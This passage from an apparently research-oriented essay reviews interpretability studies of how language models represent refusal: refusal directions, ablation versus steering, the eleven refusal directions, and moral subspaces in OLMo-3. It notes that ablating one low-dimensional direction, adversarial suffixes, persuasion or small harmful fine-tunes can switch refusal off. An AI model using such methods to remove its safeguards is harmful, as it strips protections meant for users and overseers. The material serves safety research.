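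| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

When a suffix suppresses refusal, the harmfulness signal usually remains but no longer triggers refusal. Persuasion more often changes the signal itself, as do templates on Qwen2.

Reblitz-Richardson measured what remains in OLMo-3 after the refusal direction is removed. The refusal rate on his test requests fell from 25% to zero, but a classifier could still read moral content from the activations with perfect accuracy. The model had therefore kept information that it no longer used to refuse.

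Zhao and colleagues also trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed, and the researchers report similar results for the refusal signal. If the refusal signal was still there, it can't have been the only thing that decided whether the model refused. But their measure averages similarity over all layers, so it might miss a change confined to the layers that matter.

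They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do, as one would expect if several detectors feed into a single decision about whether to refuse.

### A successful edit does not locate a mechanism

The one-direction argument also depends on the assumption that the model computes a behaviour in the place where an edit controls it. Two studies of other behaviours give reason to doubt this.

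Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied where the language model GPT-J stores facts. To locate a fact, they added noise to its subject in the prompt, then restored activations from the clean run at particular layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They did this for 652 facts, then compared the results with how well edits at different layers replaced each fact with a false one. Edits succeeded at layers where the facts didn't seem to be. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the localisation result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for the edit, facts with stronger localisation results were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13.

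Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested attention heads thought to control Alpaca-7B's truthfulness. An earlier method used classifiers to select 16 of the model's 1,024 heads and added a fixed vector to their outputs. It worked much better on these heads than on 16 random ones, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special. Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find for each set of heads. The random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to retraining the whole model. When they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five were as effective as the full retraining, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier test.

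Both studies edited models by inserting something. Adding a refusal direction is also an insertion, so its result may show where an outside signal can control the model, rather than where the model's own signal runs. Ablation is stronger evidence that the model uses a signal, because deleting an unused signal should change little. But evidence that the model uses a signal at some point isn't evidence that it computes refusal there.

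Directions optimised for their effect, like those in the concept cones, need particular caution because a search over thousands of dimensions may find a vector that changes behaviour through an accidental route. Wollschläger and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising changes to harmless replies and by showing that text can suppress one of their directions. Some risk remains because that text consists of suffixes optimised against the model, which are unlike ordinary text.

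### Eleven directions that work alike

The opposite mistake is to infer several mechanisms from several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. Each direction comes from a different set of prompts that models decline, such as hate speech, requests that are too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a human. In Gemma, most cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal.

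Adding almost any of the eleven directions had the same effect on refusal rates. The test set contained 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 that they should answer, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. With any of the directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed Qwen's refusal rates and had a weaker effect in Llama. Refusal rates close to 100% leave little room for the directions to differ, but the study also reports a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. One direction produced remarks about the model not being human, and others produced moral judgements or expressions of confusion.

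Ablation gave different results. For some of the directions, the table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused.

| Prompts used to estimate the direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Needless refusals of harmless requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
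| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| A mixture of all eleven sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Most single directions removed few refusals, but one direction estimated from the mixture removed most of them. A shared signal explains both results. Suppose that later layers read the strength s of the signal along one direction w, and that an estimated direction r has a cosine of c with w. Then

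adding α r changes the signal to s + αc

ablating r changes the signal to s(1 − c²)

When adding a direction, a researcher can make up for a low cosine by increasing α. Ablation has no such setting, so at a cosine of 0.5 it still leaves 75% of the signal.

The cosines between the eleven directions allow a rough calculation. Suppose each direction consists of the shared part along w and a private part at right angles to all the others. The cosine between any two directions is then c². If it is 0.5, ablating one direction leaves half of the signal, which may be enough for a refusal. In the average of all eleven, the private parts largely cancel, so its squared cosine with w is

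0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/11) ≈ 0.92

Ablating the average therefore leaves only about 8%. Real directions are less regular, as the spread in the table shows, but the calculation reproduces the main contrast while assuming only one shared signal.

The study's analysis of sparse autoencoder features fits this reading. The researchers found a small core of features that recur across the eleven sets and a larger group specific to particular topics or styles. The ablation evidence is less consistent. The text reports that safety-related refusals almost disappeared when the researchers ablated the direction for core safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the table's low figures for that direction. The text also reports that 30% to 50% of some other kinds of refusal remained, so the shared signal may not account for every way of declining a request.

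### Two circuits, or two classifiers and one refuser?

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova tested this question directly on Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful prompts, such as requests for weapons, and self-referential prompts, such as requests to disclose its system prompt. They found one direction for each kind of refusal, with a cosine of 0.252 between them. They then ablated the 250 sparse autoencoder features most associated with each.

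Refusals of harmful prompts and refusals of self-referential prompts can be reduced separately. Removing the features for harmful content lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 55% and left those of self-referential prompts at 100%. Removing the features for self-reference lowered refusals of self-referential prompts to 35% and left those of harmful prompts at 95%. These rates are based on a count of refusal phrases that includes soft deflections.

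If an ablation stops refusal on one kind of prompt but not another, the model may have two circuits that each carry out a refusal. It may also have two classifiers, one for each kind of prompt, that feed a shared refusal mechanism. In that case, ablating one classifier would still leave the other able to trigger refusal. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to intervene downstream of the point where the classifiers' outputs would meet.

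Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablation at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42 and scored the replies' compliance from 0 to 5. Removing the features for harmful content raised the score on harmful prompts by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Removing the features for self-reference raised the score on self-referential prompts by 0.35 at layer 9 and 0.20 at the two later layers. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the different patterns across layers as evidence for two circuits.

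Two classifiers could also work at different depths and pass their results to one shared refusal mechanism. One result favours a shared mechanism. Removing the features for harmful content raised compliance on self-referential prompts by 0.65 at layer 31, but by only 0.05 at layer 20. If the classifiers' results feed into a shared mechanism, removing features after that point should affect both kinds of prompt. Khindkar and Povarova attribute the spillover to late layers producing the language of refusal and no longer representing the reason for it. The strongest features there concern apologies and warnings, which seem like part of a shared refusal mechanism.

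The data are too limited to settle the question. Each condition has only 10 to 20 prompts, and the interval for the spillover runs from 0.05 to 1.35. The interval for the effect of the self-reference features at layer 20 includes zero, and the study tests only three layers. For another pair of refusals, Son and colleagues found that the directions for harmful and unanswerable requests largely coincide, which suggests shared machinery.

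In another experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction while the model processed self-referential prompts. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words typical of safety refusals, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates between 1.13 and 2.16. The word list includes stock phrases like "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals. Even so, the experiment shows that a direction can change the wording of refusals without changing the decision to refuse. Counting the directions that affect refusal can therefore overstate the number of mechanisms that decide whether a model refuses.

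### What remains of the argument

In most of the open models that researchers have tested, removing one direction removes refusal and adding it produces refusal, with exceptions such as GPT-OSS-20B under some choices of direction. This supports the claim that refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on a signal in very few dimensions, and that anyone who can edit a model's activations can switch refusal off by editing that signal. It is less clear that the signal has only one dimension. Many directions work, and nobody has yet compared joint ablations with the best single direction well enough to show whether they all overlap with one quantity. The result also doesn't show that refusal involves few components or a short computation.

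Defenders of the one-direction account can accept much of this. Arditi and colleagues wrote that a direction mediates refusal, which leaves open how the model detects harm. Researchers would also find concept cones and the eleven directions if they kept making imperfect estimates of a single signal. A bolder defence is that the model may need a long computation to recognise harm, but only a simple step to get from there to refusing.

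Reblitz-Richardson provides the best evidence for this bolder claim. He identified a three-dimensional subspace of OLMo-3's activations that represents moral content, then swapped larger and larger parts of it between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on its refusals stopped growing once the swap included a single direction for harm. Refusal thus seems to use much less of the model's moral knowledge than its moral judgements do.

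Training history supports the same conclusion. The moral subspace was nearly in its final form by the end of pretraining, before any safety training. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, about twice the level of a matched random control, so safety training created most of it. A small addition that uses an existing harm signal would be easy to remove without damaging the model's knowledge.

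The evidence for this account is limited. In the swap tests, about three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral subspace, so the finding that refusal uses little of that subspace doesn't show how complicated the rest is. Reblitz-Richardson ran the full series of swaps only on OLMo-3. In his comparison of other models, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew broadly on moral content, the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear, and GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could lead it into or out of a refusal.

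Measuring the refusal direction at the last token before the reply, as he and others do, also favours a low-dimensional answer. Activations at that token effectively vary in only 8 to 15 dimensions in all four models, compared with more than 33 at positions within the text in the three models for which he gives both figures. Any decision the model makes at that token has to fit into those few dimensions, however complicated the computation behind it.
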